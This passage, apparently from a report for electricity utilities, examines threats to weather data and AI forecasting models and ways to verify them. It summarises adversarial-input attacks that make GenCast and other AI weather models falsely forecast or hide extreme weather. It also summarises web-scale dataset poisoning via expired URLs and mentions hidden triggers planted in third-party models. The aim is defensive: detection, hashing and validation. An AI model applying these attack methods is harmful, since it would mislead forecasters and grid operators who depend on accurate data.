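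Satellites matter more to a global forecast than stations do. They supply about 90% of the data that centres assimilate, according to *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, and a polar-orbiting satellite scans the whole planet roughly every 12 hours. A fault in one satellite can therefore affect readings worldwide, and the centre needs other instruments to detect it.

Assimilation protects only the centre's own forecast from a faulty station. A vendor that uses the station's readings to correct that forecast locally, or a utility that buys them, is still exposed to their errors.

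### The GenCast study

Google's AI weather model GenCast produces a set of alternative forecasts. Erik Imgrund, Thorsten Eisenhofer and Konrad Rieck, computer scientists in Berlin, tested whether tiny changes to its inputs could make it falsely forecast extreme weather. They used ERA5 data for 2022 and picked 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres. For each site, they chose a random time and tried to raise the wind, temperature or rainfall forecast for it by altering the model's starting conditions from two days before.

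The simulated attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, and can change the gridded estimate of the current weather. Imgrund and colleagues capped the added noise at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the error of the short forecast used in assimilation. If that standard deviation is 1°C, the cap is 0.0025°C. They meant the cap to be smaller than the change an attacker could make with one satellite. About 100 satellites feed ECMWF's system, so an average one would account for roughly 1% of the total observation error.

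| Forecast quantity | Noise needed to fake an extreme | Change at the 0.25% cap | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed, 12-hour average | About 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6°C | 2.96% |
| Rainfall in 12 hours | Under 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

The changes at the cap appear to be averages over all the sites and times, so some individual forecasts moved further. The detection rates are for the smaller amounts of noise in the second column. Noise at the full cap would be easier to detect, so the largest effects and the lowest detection rates come from different attacks. The detection test favoured the defender in one respect by assuming the defender knew exactly how much noise the data normally contains.

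The three researchers also hid real events by adding noise, up to the cap, two and a half days before each peak. They removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the target region and moved the forecast landfall of Hurricane Katrina (2005) away from New Orleans. They erased the European heat wave of 2006, but the altered forecast gave temperatures of 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, which any forecaster would question in summer.

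A utility would probably also question the largest false temperatures. In the earlier example, where load rises by 300 MW per degree, an extra 24.6 degrees would add 7,380 MW to the forecast. An error of two degrees would be more dangerous because it looks ordinary. Imgrund and colleagues do not report how much noise would cause a two-degree error, but it is presumably less than a false extreme requires.

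### Obstacles to a real attack

This was live input manipulation, and nobody altered GenCast or its training data.

Assimilation would be the main obstacle for a real attacker. Imgrund and colleagues made minute changes across the whole finished grid, which holds more than five million values, although their abstract describes a change to less than 0.1% of the measurements. Someone who controls a satellite can alter only what that satellite reports. The centre then averages those reports with other data and spreads their influence over the surrounding area in a physically consistent way, so a finely tuned pattern might not survive. The researchers acknowledge that working on the grid could make the attack seem theoretical, but they defend the approach by arguing that their noise limit is realistic.

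The assumption that the attacker knows the model is easier to accept, since developers have published many leading AI weather models in full, and both attackers and utilities can download them. Without that knowledge, an attacker would have to learn by trial and error. The study estimates that 1,000 trials, a low number for such attacks, would take 500 days on a model that runs every 12 hours.

The attacker would also have to manipulate successive runs, because centres issue new forecasts several times a day and a utility that schedules power plants a day ahead will use the latest one. If the manipulation stopped after one run, the next forecast for the same afternoon would jump back. A utility can watch for such jumps by comparing successive forecasts for the same hour, although real weather also causes some.

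The exact figures may not apply to the models now in use. The test used a one-degree grid, with points about 110 km apart from north to south, and the median of only five GenCast forecasts. AIFS has a much finer grid and a different design, and Google's current model no longer generates forecasts the way GenCast did.

But other AI models have the same general weakness. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, an earlier AI model, with full knowledge of the model. They made its 24-hour forecast resemble a chosen false weather map more closely than the true weather. Changing only the temperature data, or only the data for South America, also altered the forecast substantially. They note that random noise had barely moved FourCastNet's average forecast in earlier tests, so good performance on ordinary noisy data is weak evidence of resistance to a deliberate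 attack.

*Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) targets a predicted cyclone track. A utility's load forecast is similarly derived from a weather model's output, though none of these studies attacked a load forecast through a global weather model.

### Comparing an AI forecast with a physical one

These attacks could exploit the real atmosphere's sensitivity or a defect in the AI model, and it is crucial to know which. Small differences in today's weather grow into large ones, so an accurate model should show some sensitivity. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), which also uses GenCast, draws this distinction and looks only for physically plausible changes.

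The size of the GenCast effect points to a defect. Assuming a 1°C background error, changes capped at 0.0025°C produced an error nearly 10,000 times as large within two days. The ordinary error in the starting conditions is 400 times the cap, yet two-day temperature forecasts are not normally wrong by 25°C. Ordinary errors are less well aligned than an attacker's changes, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it.

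If the cause is a defect in the AI model, a physical model started from the same altered grid should still forecast fairly normal weather, and comparing the two models' forecasts would reveal the problem. Imgrund and colleagues consider such a comparison inadequate. A centre that checks only when the AI model predicts an extreme will miss an attack that hides one, and a disagreement does not prove tampering. The centre or utility can address the first objection by comparing the forecasts every day. The second matters little to a control room, which can hold extra reserve without knowing the cause of the disagreement.

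The comparison can miss large errors in the analysis, because AIFS and ECMWF's physical model start from the same analysis. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) confirms this for AIFS's ensemble version too.

Checking whether a forecast is physically realistic may also help detect tampering. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, Froelich and Engelke (2026) attacked GraphCast, whose design NOAA's AI model uses. They could change the forecast paths of tropical cyclones, but the altered forecasts had unrealistic changes in temperature and wind from place to place. A check could look for these changes, but it would have to distinguish them from ordinary blurring, since AI forecasts are often somewhat blurred even without an attack.

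Accidental noise is a separate problem, and models differ in how they handle it. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) found that strong random noise in the starting data severely disturbed AIFS and GraphCast, while Microsoft's Aurora mostly removed it. That noise was far stronger than in the GenCast study, so the result applies more to badly corrupted input files than to subtle attacks.

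### The call to delay AI forecasts

Imgrund and colleagues argue that large-scale use of AI weather models should wait unless centres can fully trust their data sources. But ECMWF put its AI model, AIFS, into operation on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), about two months before the first version of the GenCast study appeared. NOAA launched its AI model that December, after the study was published.

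The nearest thing to a reply is a white paper by the technology company Eviden, written under contract to ECMWF and reviewed by two of its staff. In *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) say that nobody has seen such an attack outside theoretical work. They still consider manipulation of live inputs a more serious threat than poisoned training data, and do not rule out that a state might tamper with its own satellites. They recommend secure data sources, continuous monitoring and red-team tests, but do not recommend pausing deployment.

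The paper is less convincing when it describes similar attacks on physical models as unfeasible because of the cost and time. It also explains that weather centres have long used adjoint models, which work backwards from a forecast to find which inputs affect it most. A well-resourced state could presumably do this too. Physical models probably have the advantage of lacking the AI models' artificial sensitivities, but this needs to be tested.

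Requiring fully trusted sources is unrealistic, since even the older physical models never had them. The evidence so far does not seem strong enough to justify giving up the AI model's accuracy at a centre that runs both AI and physical models and compares them. A utility that relies on a single AI forecast has more reason to be cautious.

The documented case of interference with a centre's satellite data was cruder. In September 2014, intruders compromised four NOAA websites and temporarily disrupted satellite imagery feeds, according to Arif and colleagues, who do not mention any false values in the data.

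### Forecasting without assimilation

Researchers are building models that take in observations directly, which could remove the main obstacle to the GenCast attack. Imgrund and colleagues warn that an attacker could then calculate how each false observation would affect the forecast, without having to predict how assimilation would change that observation.

ECMWF's version is GraphDOP, a research model that forecasts from 12 hours of satellite and conventional observations. It uses neither ERA5 nor a physical model's output. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues) compared it with ECMWF's physical model at the same resolution for June 2022. At stations in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP's typical error in temperature two metres above the ground started at 1.8°C, against 2.4°C for the physical model, and GraphDOP kept its advantage until the fourth day. The physical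 model forecast the upper atmosphere better after about the first day, and GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter.

At 300 MW per degree, the difference of 0.6 degrees amounts to 180 MW before any local correction, so utilities have good reason to want such forecasts. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes ECMWF's ambition to run an observation-only system in parallel with the existing one. Users could then check the assimilation itself, which they cannot do by comparing AIFS with the physical model. The observation-only system would still use the same satellites and stations as the existing one.

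Google has already put a partial version into operation. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that combines ECMWF's analysis with raw images from geostationary satellites and issues a new forecast every hour. At 14:00 UTC it can use images from 13:00, while the latest available analysis is from 06:00. The newer images make short-range forecasts more accurate, particularly for rain. However, a faulty image could affect a forecast within about an hour, without assimilation to reduce the error first.

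Google also trains WeatherNext 3 on station readings, including those from roughly 5,000 airports. The production model's training data runs to 30 June 2026, so it could include the false Paris readings from April unless Google filtered them out. Those two brief spikes would have little effect among the more than 40 million hourly readings that 5,000 airports produce in a year, but a fault shared by thousands of stations could have a larger effect.

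*Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that systems based only on observations would be vulnerable to interruptions, calibration changes and upgrades in the observing network. A physical forecast can carry information forward through a gap in the data, while an observation-only model must work from input unlike its training data.

### ERA5 as a common training set

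Most AI weather models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The Chinese company Huawei trained Pangu-Weather on ERA5 data for 1979–2017, according to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026). ECMWF trained AIFS on ERA5 for 1979–2018 and then on its own operational analyses, according to *MAUSAM* (2025). *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes a newer ECMWF model, trained in the same two steps, that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Google trained WeatherNext 3 on ERA5 for 1959–2015 and on ECMWF's analyses and short forecasts for later years.

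Even the part of WeatherNext 3 that learns from stations relies partly on ECMWF data. Google found strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. It reduced them by adding 2,000 artificial stations per hour, with values from ERA5 or ECMWF's more recent data.

ERA5 has known errors, especially in rainfall and temperature near the ground, and Rasp and colleagues say that models trained only on such data inherit them. Suppose ERA5 is 1.5°C too cool on the hottest afternoons along a coast. Three AI models trained on it may all make the same error, and a vendor's blend of the three would then contain it too. A correction based on the average error over recent weeks will not remove it if most of those days were mild. If load rises by 300 MW per degree, the utility's load forecast would be up to 450 MW too low on the hottest days. Later training on operational analyses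 can reduce such an error, but those analyses also come from ECMWF and may share it.

The error can remain hidden because researchers often use ERA5 to score the models as well. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* does so for ECMWF's models, and *FuXiWeather2* (2026) treats ERA5 as the truth when it tests a Chinese AI system. Reproducing ERA5's error on the coast improves a model's score on this kind of test. A utility should ask for scores against station readings, preferably from stations that the developer left out of training. Google set aside 5% of its land stations for this purpose.

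ECMWF also revises ERA5. It first publishes preliminary values about five days behind real time and replaces them with final ones two to three months later. It also reran the years 2000 to 2006, as ERA5.1, to correct a cold bias high in the atmosphere. That correction matters little for a load model that uses ground temperatures, but it may matter for an AI weather model, which is also trained on upper-air data. Anyone who trains a model on ERA5 should record the version and download date, since two copies of the same month may differ.

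Deliberate poisoning of ERA5 seems unlikely. Mahendran and colleagues call it impractical, because an attacker would need access to the data and could affect only models trained afterwards, while others could easily detect changes to such a well-documented dataset. Many organisations hold copies, and comparing them would reveal a change made after ECMWF released the data, but not an earlier error such as a false rainfall record.

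### Upgrades and lost observations

Ordinary changes at public centres are much more likely to disturb a utility's training history. ECMWF's upgrade of 12 May 2026, for example, affected other organisations' models as well as the first version of AIFS. To prepare WeatherNext 3, Google added experimental data from the new system for 20 January to 11 May and continued training on live data until the end of June. The model therefore had about five months of data from the new system, and none from July to December. A utility that retrains on forecasts from after the upgrade has a similar gap until it has collected a full year.

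Losing an instrument, by contrast, usually makes forecasts less certain without pushing them in one direction. In the earlier example, losing one of ten stations raises the expected error of the estimate by only 5%, while losing the only station raises it by 41%. The same applies to satellites on a larger scale. In *FuXiWeather2*, withholding any satellite's data generally made the estimate of current weather worse. Between June and August 2025, NOAA retired three old polar-orbiting satellites, NOAA-15, NOAA-18 and NOAA-19. Newer satellites make similar measurements, which should limit the effect on forecasts.

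The United States has also cut observations from weather balloons, which measure the air from the ground to the stratosphere. In March 2025 the National Weather Service, citing a lack of staff, suspended launches at Omaha, Nebraska, and Rapid City, South Dakota, and reduced six other sites from two launches a day to one. By the middle of that year, the agency had lost more than 500 employees to dismissals and early retirements. A few missing balloons should have little effect on an average day's forecast, but they matter more when a storm is forming near one of the gaps. The staff shortage may also slow repairs to ground stations.

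A small loss of forecast accuracy has a modest effect on a load model. In the earlier example of temperature uncertainty, the forecast error was 4°F, and the model's slope on forecast temperature should have been 80% of its slope on observed temperature. If the error grows by a tenth, the slope should fall to 77%. A model trained on the older forecasts would then overreact by about 4%.

To find a break in the record, an analyst can subtract the station reading from the archived forecast each day and compare the average difference before and after a suspected date. The uncertainty of that comparison is:

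standard error = s × √(2/m), where m = n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

Here s is the day-to-day spread of the differences, n is the number of days on each side, and r is the correlation between one day's difference and the next. Suppose the average shifts by 0.8°C, with a spread of 2°C, 60 days on each side and a correlation of 0.3. Each set of 60 days is then equivalent to about 32 independent days, and the standard error is 0.5°C. The shift is 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence.

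Comparing the forecasts with those of a second weather centre can make a shift easier to detect. If the difference between the two centres' forecasts has a spread of 1°C and the same correlation, the same shift is 3.2 times the standard error and much harder to dismiss. This method works for an upgrade at one centre but may miss the loss of a satellite that both centres used, so the analyst still needs the comparison with stations.

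The analyst should test the dates of announced upgrades first, because a search through every date in a year will turn up some apparent breaks by chance. Comparing the same months in different years also helps, since forecasts made in April and July may differ for seasonal reasons. An upgrade is likely to change the average difference, while a lost instrument is more likely to increase the spread of the differences. If a balloon site has dropped one of its two daily launches, the analyst can check whether forecasts that start near the missing launch have become less accurate than those that start 12 hours later. Deliberate changes to the forecasts for a few hot afternoons might not change the average or the spread enough to notice, so hot days need separate checks.

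Once the analyst has found a break, the best remedy is a set of forecasts for past dates made with the new version. AI models make it easier for a supplier to rebuild several years of archived forecasts after an upgrade, because they use less energy. AIFS-SUBS, for example, uses about 200 times less energy per forecast than ECMWF's physical model. But if the rebuilt forecasts still start from the old analyses, a break caused by a change in assimilation will remain.

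## Verifying vendor feeds and stored weather histories

Public weather centres announce their upgrades, but a utility's weather data can also change at the vendor, in transit, or years after purchase. Encryption, checksums and digital signatures protect against some of these changes. They don't show that a temperature is correct, so a utility also needs its own record of what it received and when.

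### What can go wrong between vendor and utility

Utilities usually download weather data with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer. A thief who steals the key can download data at the utility's expense or use up its daily allowance so that the feed stops, but normally can't change the values the utility receives. A stolen key is more dangerous if it also gives access to the account settings, where the thief could switch the station or the units, or if it allows uploads, as some private station owners' keys do.

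An intruder inside the vendor's own systems can do more harm because they can alter temperatures before the vendor sends them. The altered data will arrive on time, in the right format and over the usual connection.

Units usually change by accident. If a program reads a summer temperature in Fahrenheit as Celsius, the result fails the simplest limit check. Unit errors in wind speeds are harder to catch, because 8 metres per second is about 16 knots and either number looks ordinary in a column headed "wind".

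Time labels can shift too. ECMWF warned in *Issue affecting some parameters from the ERA5 post-processed daily statistics* (June 2026) that the daily maximum and minimum temperatures in one ERA5 product covered a period shifted one hour from the day the user had chosen. Most daily highs would have been right anyway because they come in the afternoon. The values most at risk were for days when the temperature changed sharply around midnight. ECMWF removed the faulty fields from its download form, but the API still supplied them, so a utility's automatic downloads could have kept collecting them.

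Vendors may also fill gaps without marking the filled values. Suppose a station fails from 10:00 to 18:00 on a hot day, and the vendor fills the gap with a straight line from 24°C to 28°C. The archive then gives 26.5°C for 15:00. If the true temperature was 33°C, the load model from the earlier examples is trained on an hour that pairs 26.5°C with 4,500 MW of cooling load, although that temperature normally brings 2,550 MW.

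A frozen value can also hide a gap. Blatchford and Sahib (2008), in *Improving Forecasting Through Accurate Data*, counted about 3,800 hours of bad data from 13 Californian wind farms in six weeks. Over half came from readings that stopped changing during site outages. Many farms powered their measuring equipment from the same lines as the turbines, so the equipment and turbines failed together. Each value in a training table needs a flag showing whether it was measured or estimated, because an analyst can't reliably tell afterwards.

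### What encryption, checksums and signatures prove

An encrypted connection, such as HTTPS, lets the utility's software confirm that it has reached the vendor's server. It also stops outsiders from reading or altering data in transit, but it does not protect the data after it arrives.

A checksum is a short number that software computes from a file. The strongest kind comes from a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one temperature from 31.2 to 31.3 produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since someone hashed it.

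Simpler checksums detect only accidental changes. Vaisala's *Radiosonde message authentication* explains that the messages weather balloons send to the ground carry checksums that detect transmission errors but provide no authentication or integrity protection. Someone who alters a message can compute a new checksum to match. A SHA-256 hash has the same weakness if the vendor keeps it on the same server as the file, because an intruder can replace both. The utility should get the hash by a separate route or compute its own on first delivery.

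To sign a file digitally, the vendor combines the file's hash with a private key that only the vendor holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who issued the file, even if it came from a cloud mirror or an old disk. But if an intruder controls the vendor's processing, the vendor's server may automatically sign false temperatures.

| Problem | Encrypted connection | Hash from first delivery | Vendor's signature |
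|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider alters data in transit | Prevents it | Detects it only if the hash came separately | Detects it |
| Someone edits the utility's stored copy | No help | Detects it | Detects it |
| Vendor revises an old history | No help | Detects it | Passes the new version |
| Intruder alters new data at the vendor | No help | No help | Usually passes it |
| Station measured the wrong temperature | No help | No help | No help |

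*Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) describes a related problem in data warehouses. If software misreads the source and then checks the stored table against what it read, the two match and the check passes. The remedy is an independent count of the rows at the source, or a signed hash from a separately controlled system. For weather data, a row count would reveal missing hours, but detecting false temperatures requires comparing them with an outside measurement, such as the public reading from Bradley airport.

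In *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction*, Ramavajjala and Mitra (2023) compared forecasts with over 700 million station observations from 2020. The AI model FourCastNet beat ECMWF's physical model when they scored both against ERA5, but the two were nearly equal against the stations. A checksum on the ERA5 files could not have revealed this difference. The comparison discarded station temperatures more than 20°C away from ERA5's value, which removes readings from many broken sensors but would also hide an error of that size in ERA5.

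### Which suppliers publish checksums or signatures

National weather services exchange observations and forecasts through WIS 2.0, a system run by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency. When a service publishes new data, it sends subscribers a message with a download link. WMO's *WIS2 Notification Message Encoding* (2024) defines an "integrity" field in that message for a hash such as SHA-256 or SHA-512. The field is recommended but not required, and its stated purpose is to detect corruption during download.

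Some publishers do use it. In WMO's *WIS2 key concepts*, a sample message for a Brazilian station includes a SHA-512 hash. A script from NWP SAF, a European group that writes software for satellite data, computes such a hash for every file it announces.

The field offers little protection against a deliberate attack. The standard defines no field for a digital signature, so someone who could alter both the message and the file could make them agree. It also permits unencrypted downloads over HTTP and FTP, and states that "No security considerations have been made". Its time stamps are useful for tracking revisions. If a message has the same observation time as an earlier one but a newer publication time, the data is a new version. A utility or vendor that saves these messages gets a log of corrections at almost no cost.

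ERA5 users have had to improvise ways to verify their copies. In *Efficient way to verify that local data matches data on CDS?*, Peter asked on ECMWF's user forum for a checksum or version number, because repeating an old request to its Climate Data Store might return different data. The only method he knew was to download everything again. Another user computed SHA-256 hashes for thousands of gigabytes of ERA5 files and published the list as *Downloading CDS data*. These hashes can show that a file matches that user's copy, but ECMWF does not guarantee them.

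NOAA distributes much of its data through Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These cloud platforms generally attach a checksum to each stored file, which can confirm that the file downloaded intact but is not a signature from NOAA. The cloud copy may not be permanent. *NOAA Open Data Dissemination* (Willett, Brannock and colleagues, 2023) states that the cloud programme "is not a data archive" and that other NOAA offices, such as the National Centers for Environmental Information (NCEI), are responsible for archiving. According to *World Ocean Database 2023*, NCEI stores incoming data exactly as received, with a checksum, and keeps every earlier version. It puts only the newest version online, so a utility should keep its own copy of any version it uses to train a model.

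Commercial suppliers can provide hashes too. Capella Space, which sells satellite radar images, includes SHA-256 and MD5 hashes with each order, according to its help page *Digital signature digest file*. Despite its title, the page mentions no signing key. A buyer offered a "signature" should therefore ask which public key verifies it.

### Datasets that change after publication

Concern about training data that changes after publication comes largely from research on image datasets. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten datasets that consist of captions and web addresses in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the curators looked at them. Some of the addresses had expired, so anyone could buy them and substitute different images. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images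 in either of two large datasets. They bought a few addresses to count downloads but served no false images, and they found no evidence that anyone had carried out this attack.

In a test on the researchers' own copy of one dataset, replacing 1,000 of about 400 million images made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. This figure should not be applied to load models, which learn a few broad relationships from far less data. The weakness in delivery does apply to weather data, because a vendor can return different values each time it receives a request for "Hartford, hourly temperature, 2016 to 2025", just as a web address can return different content.

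Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a SHA-256 hash for every image, and six of the datasets now include them. Three large datasets released later still had none. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the original hash. Websites often make harmless changes such as resizing and recompressing images, so a mismatch is a reason to look for a cause but is weak evidence of tampering.

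Later methods also locate the change within the file. *Data-NoMAD* (2025) describes a tool for survey researchers that stores a hash for each column at download, so a later reader can see which column someone edited. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity on Blockchain* (2026) hashes tables by row and column, because a hash of the whole file shows only whether something changed. It puts the hashes on a public blockchain, but a utility gets most of the benefit by keeping them in a log that its data staff cannot edit.

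A newer concern is that AI systems may choose the data themselves. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) finds that AI agents doing research can pick up manipulated public datasets. Its remedies include checking a dataset's popularity and comparing the dataset with others on the same topic. Comparison works much better for weather data, because several organisations usually hold records for the same airport and download counts are weak evidence of accuracy.

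Weather histories also change through ordinary corrections. ECMWF's preliminary ERA5 values, called ERA5T, normally become final unchanged. ECMWF once expected serious differences only every few years, if at all. In December 2021, it told users that final values for September to December would differ because faulty snow-depth readings from Central Asia had entered the assimilation (ECMWF, 2021). The same kind of problem in the Alps affected data for July to October 2024. According to a later notice on ECMWF's user forum, data from 1 January 2025 was degraded and being corrected.

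Averages can hide how large these revisions are. EMD (2021), a Danish maker of wind-energy software, compared preliminary and final wind speeds 100 metres above the ground. Monthly averages differed by about 0.1 metres per second, but single hours differed by as much as 10 to 15. A typical turbine goes from standstill to full power over a range of about 10 metres per second, so some hours could change from no output to full output. After the 2024 revision, EMD advised customers to replace the data and redo any calculations (*ERA5 data from July to October 2024 will differ from ERA5T*, 2024).

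Vendors themselves sometimes substitute data from another source. *Gridded ERA5 Data Availability Timing* (2025), from Atmospheric G2 (AG2), gives the schedule for data the company sells as ERA5. Each hour first appears on the same day with a provisional value from GFS, NOAA's global forecast model. The ERA5 value replaces it seven days later. That value is presumably still ECMWF's preliminary one, so the hour could change again when the final ERA5 value is released.

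AG2 documents this, but it can still cause errors in a utility's forecasts. Suppose the utility's load model uses yesterday's temperature as an input. When the model runs, that temperature comes from GFS, but a training table built from older data holds only ERA5 values. If GFS is one degree warmer than ERA5 at that location in summer, the live forecast could be up to 300 MW too high. An analyst checking the archive a week later would find no error, because ERA5 values would have replaced the GFS values the model used.

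### Storing and freezing the data

A utility can detect such substitutions if it keeps what it received. The procedure has five steps:

1. Store every delivery exactly as it arrived, along with the request, the time and any version number. Software should never overwrite this copy.
2. Hash it at once with SHA-256. Convert the values to fixed units, time zone and rounding, and hash these separately for each station and month.
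3. Write the hashes to a log on a separate system, where the account that downloads the data can add entries but not change or delete them.
4. Download the older data again at regular intervals and compare it with the first copy.
5. Build each training table as a numbered snapshot, freeze it, and train only from frozen snapshots. Record the snapshot's hash with the model.

The second set of hashes prevents false alarms when a vendor changes the file format or the order of the columns, which gives the raw file a new hash even though every temperature is the same. Ten years of monthly hashes for 23 stations come to 2,760 per variable, and a mismatch identifies the station and month. Three hourly variables for those stations over the same period amount to about six million values, which need only roughly 50 megabytes of storage. Archived forecasts take more space because each hour has many forecasts.

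The log should also record whether ERA5 values are preliminary. In GRIB files, a code distinguishes preliminary from final data. According to older ECMWF documentation, netCDF files lacked this mark if they held only one kind, so a utility with old netCDF files may have to infer the status from the download date.

The training program should check the snapshot's hash when it loads the data, because someone could have changed the file since a check made the previous week.

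Waiting before freezing new data also helps. Carlini and colleagues considered a similar delay for Wikipedia, whose periodic snapshots can preserve vandalism that editors soon remove. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught before the snapshot from 50% to 90%. A utility could wait three months for final ERA5 values, but that delay is impossible for models that learn from the past two days, so their live data needs stricter checks.

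A frozen snapshot preserves errors as well as good data. When a correction arrives, the analyst should build a new snapshot and keep the old one, then train a model on each and compare their forecasts. *PaMIR* (2026), a collection of public credit datasets, similarly pins each source to a fixed version, stores the expected results, and reruns the tests whenever something changes. Its automatic system cannot download the datasets hosted on Kaggle, a data-sharing site, so contributors test those on their own machines. A utility may face a similar obstacle if its vendor's licence restricts repeated downloads or permanent copies.

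### The same ten years, bought twice

Suppose a utility buys hourly temperatures for one station from 2016 to 2025, a total of 87,672 hours. It buys the same history again eleven months later. The file hashes differ, so an analyst compares the values:

| Difference in the second copy | Hours | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65,936 | |
| Less than 0.1°C | 17,500 | Rounding or unit conversion |
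| Blank before, now filled | 312 | Gap filling |
| 0.8°C warmer, November 2018 to March 2019 | 3,624 | Corrected sensor or different station |
| 3°C cooler on the afternoons of the 50 hottest days | 300 | Unknown |

The ten-year average rises by only 0.02°C, so an analyst comparing averages would conclude that nothing important had happened. The largest group of changes is harmless, but the smallest, at 300 hours, matters most because it affects the hottest days.

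The figures below assume that the history contains 1,000 hot days, with temperatures distributed as in the earlier example of the poorly shaded sensor. If the first copy was right, a model trained on the second has a slope of 314 MW per degree instead of 300, and over-forecasts demand on a 33°C day by about 150 MW. If the second copy was right, the first contains the same 3-degree fault as that sensor's readings, and the utility's existing model under-forecasts demand on the same day by about 180 MW. Rejecting the second copy out of caution could leave the utility short of power in a heat wave.

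The comparison doesn't show which copy is right, but it leaves the analyst only 50 days to check. The best place to start is the public record for the same station. Demand provides a second test, because a three-degree difference should change it by about 900 MW. The analyst can fit the load model to the other 950 days and see which set of temperatures better explains demand on the 50 hottest.

Deliberate tampering could produce this pattern, but so could a new correction for sunlight on the sensor or a filter that removes too many extreme values. The vendor's change log and access records might show which it was. Until the cause is known, the utility should keep using the first snapshot, test a model trained on the second, and hold some extra reserve on very hot days.

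### An error left in California's archive

Archived data can also be wrong even if it has not been altered. On 10 December 2024, California's grid operator, CAISO, announced an error in the net load forecast shown on its public website and mobile app. Net load is demand minus wind and solar output. CAISO's *Correction to Net Load Forecast on Today’s Outlook effective 12/11/24* (2024) explains that the calculation had included 40 to 586 MW too much renewable output since February 2023 because of how it handled hybrid resources (typically solar plants with batteries). The published forecast was too low by the same amount.

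CAISO planned to correct forecasts from 11 December onwards, but not earlier ones "at this time", because the error had not affected the actual values. That decision is reasonable for people who want to know how much power California used, but less helpful for those who train models on the forecasts.

This was an accident, and it affected a forecast derived partly from weather, not weather data itself. The notice covers only the public figures, so the people most exposed were outsiders such as power traders and researchers. Suppose the published forecast was too low by an average of 300 MW. CAISO gives no average, but this is near the middle of its range. A model trained on those 22 months to predict actual net load from the published forecast would learn to add 300 MW. It would work well until 11 December 2024, when the forecasts were corrected, and its predictions would then be 300 MW too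 high.

Retraining removes the error only slowly. By December 2026 the record contains about 22 months of wrong forecasts and 24 months of correct ones, and a model fitted to all of it still adds about 145 MW. If the original error was larger at midday, a model that uses the hour of the day will also learn that pattern.

This archive would have passed every technical safeguard, since the connection could be encrypted, the file signed, and each new download identical to the first. An analyst could have looked for a lasting shift in the gap between forecast and actual net load, but a 300 MW shift is hard to detect. If the gap has a day-to-day spread of 1,000 MW and a correlation of 0.3 between successive days, the shift is only 1.2 standard errors after 60 days on each side of the change, and takes about a year on each side to reach 3.

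Data providers do not always correct old errors. In 2016, ECMWF replaced faulty sea-ice fields in one of its forecast archives and advised users to download them again, but for some faulty seasonal forecasts it states that "archived (wrong) data won't be overwritten". There is a good case for leaving the original alone, since an archived forecast is supposed to show what people saw at the time. Publishing the corrected values in a separate column would keep that record and give modellers usable data.

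Without such a column, users of CAISO's archive can drop the forecasts from before 11 December 2024 or add a marker for that period so that the model learns a separate correction for it. The marker removes only the average error, and the error varied between 40 and 586 MW. Dropping the earlier forecasts is probably better, since two years of corrected forecasts are now available.

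## Vetting forecasting models trained by someone else

A utility that freezes and hashes its training data has a record of what its own load model learned from. It has no such record for a forecasting model that another organisation trained on data the utility never held. That model may have learned errors in the data. It may score well in the utility's tests because its training data covered the test period. It may also respond to a hidden trigger that someone planted.

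### What the utility receives

A utility can download AI weather models such as ECMWF's AIFS, NVIDIA's FourCastNet models, and Google's GraphCast and GenCast, and run them on its own computers. EPRI's *Load Forecasting Initiative* advises system operators to prepare to use forecasts from AI weather models in their operational tools and to validate those forecasts. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* describes how the company Silurian AI adapted its weather model to readings from Hydro-Québec's own stations and icing sensors, which reduced temperature errors by 15% compared with physical models. This was a research project, so it doesn't show that Hydro-Québec relies on the model every day.

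Developers of AI weather models usually state which datasets and years they trained on. The buyer can inspect the weights (the numbers the model learned) and rerun forecasts for past dates. A buyer that runs such a model in-house still gets any errors the model inherited from ERA5 and still needs a weather centre's analyses.

General time-series models learn from many kinds of data, such as electricity use, road traffic and retail sales. A utility can use one as delivered or adjust it with its own load history (fine-tuning). *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) reports a research test of models including Amazon's Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM 2.5 and Salesforce's Moirai 2.0. The test used past load from ISO New England, CAISO and an unnamed North American utility. When the models had no information about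 future weather, a fine-tuned Chronos-2 was the most accurate on all three datasets, with average errors between 2.55% and 3.23%. TimesFM 2.5 and Moirai 2.0 were less accurate, but they received only past load, so a false weather feed could not have affected them directly.

Extra inputs do not always help such a model. In the *FETS Benchmark* (2026), adding them to past values raised TimesFM's median error score on load data from 0.037 to 0.106, but lowered it on wind and solar output from 0.566 to 0.412.

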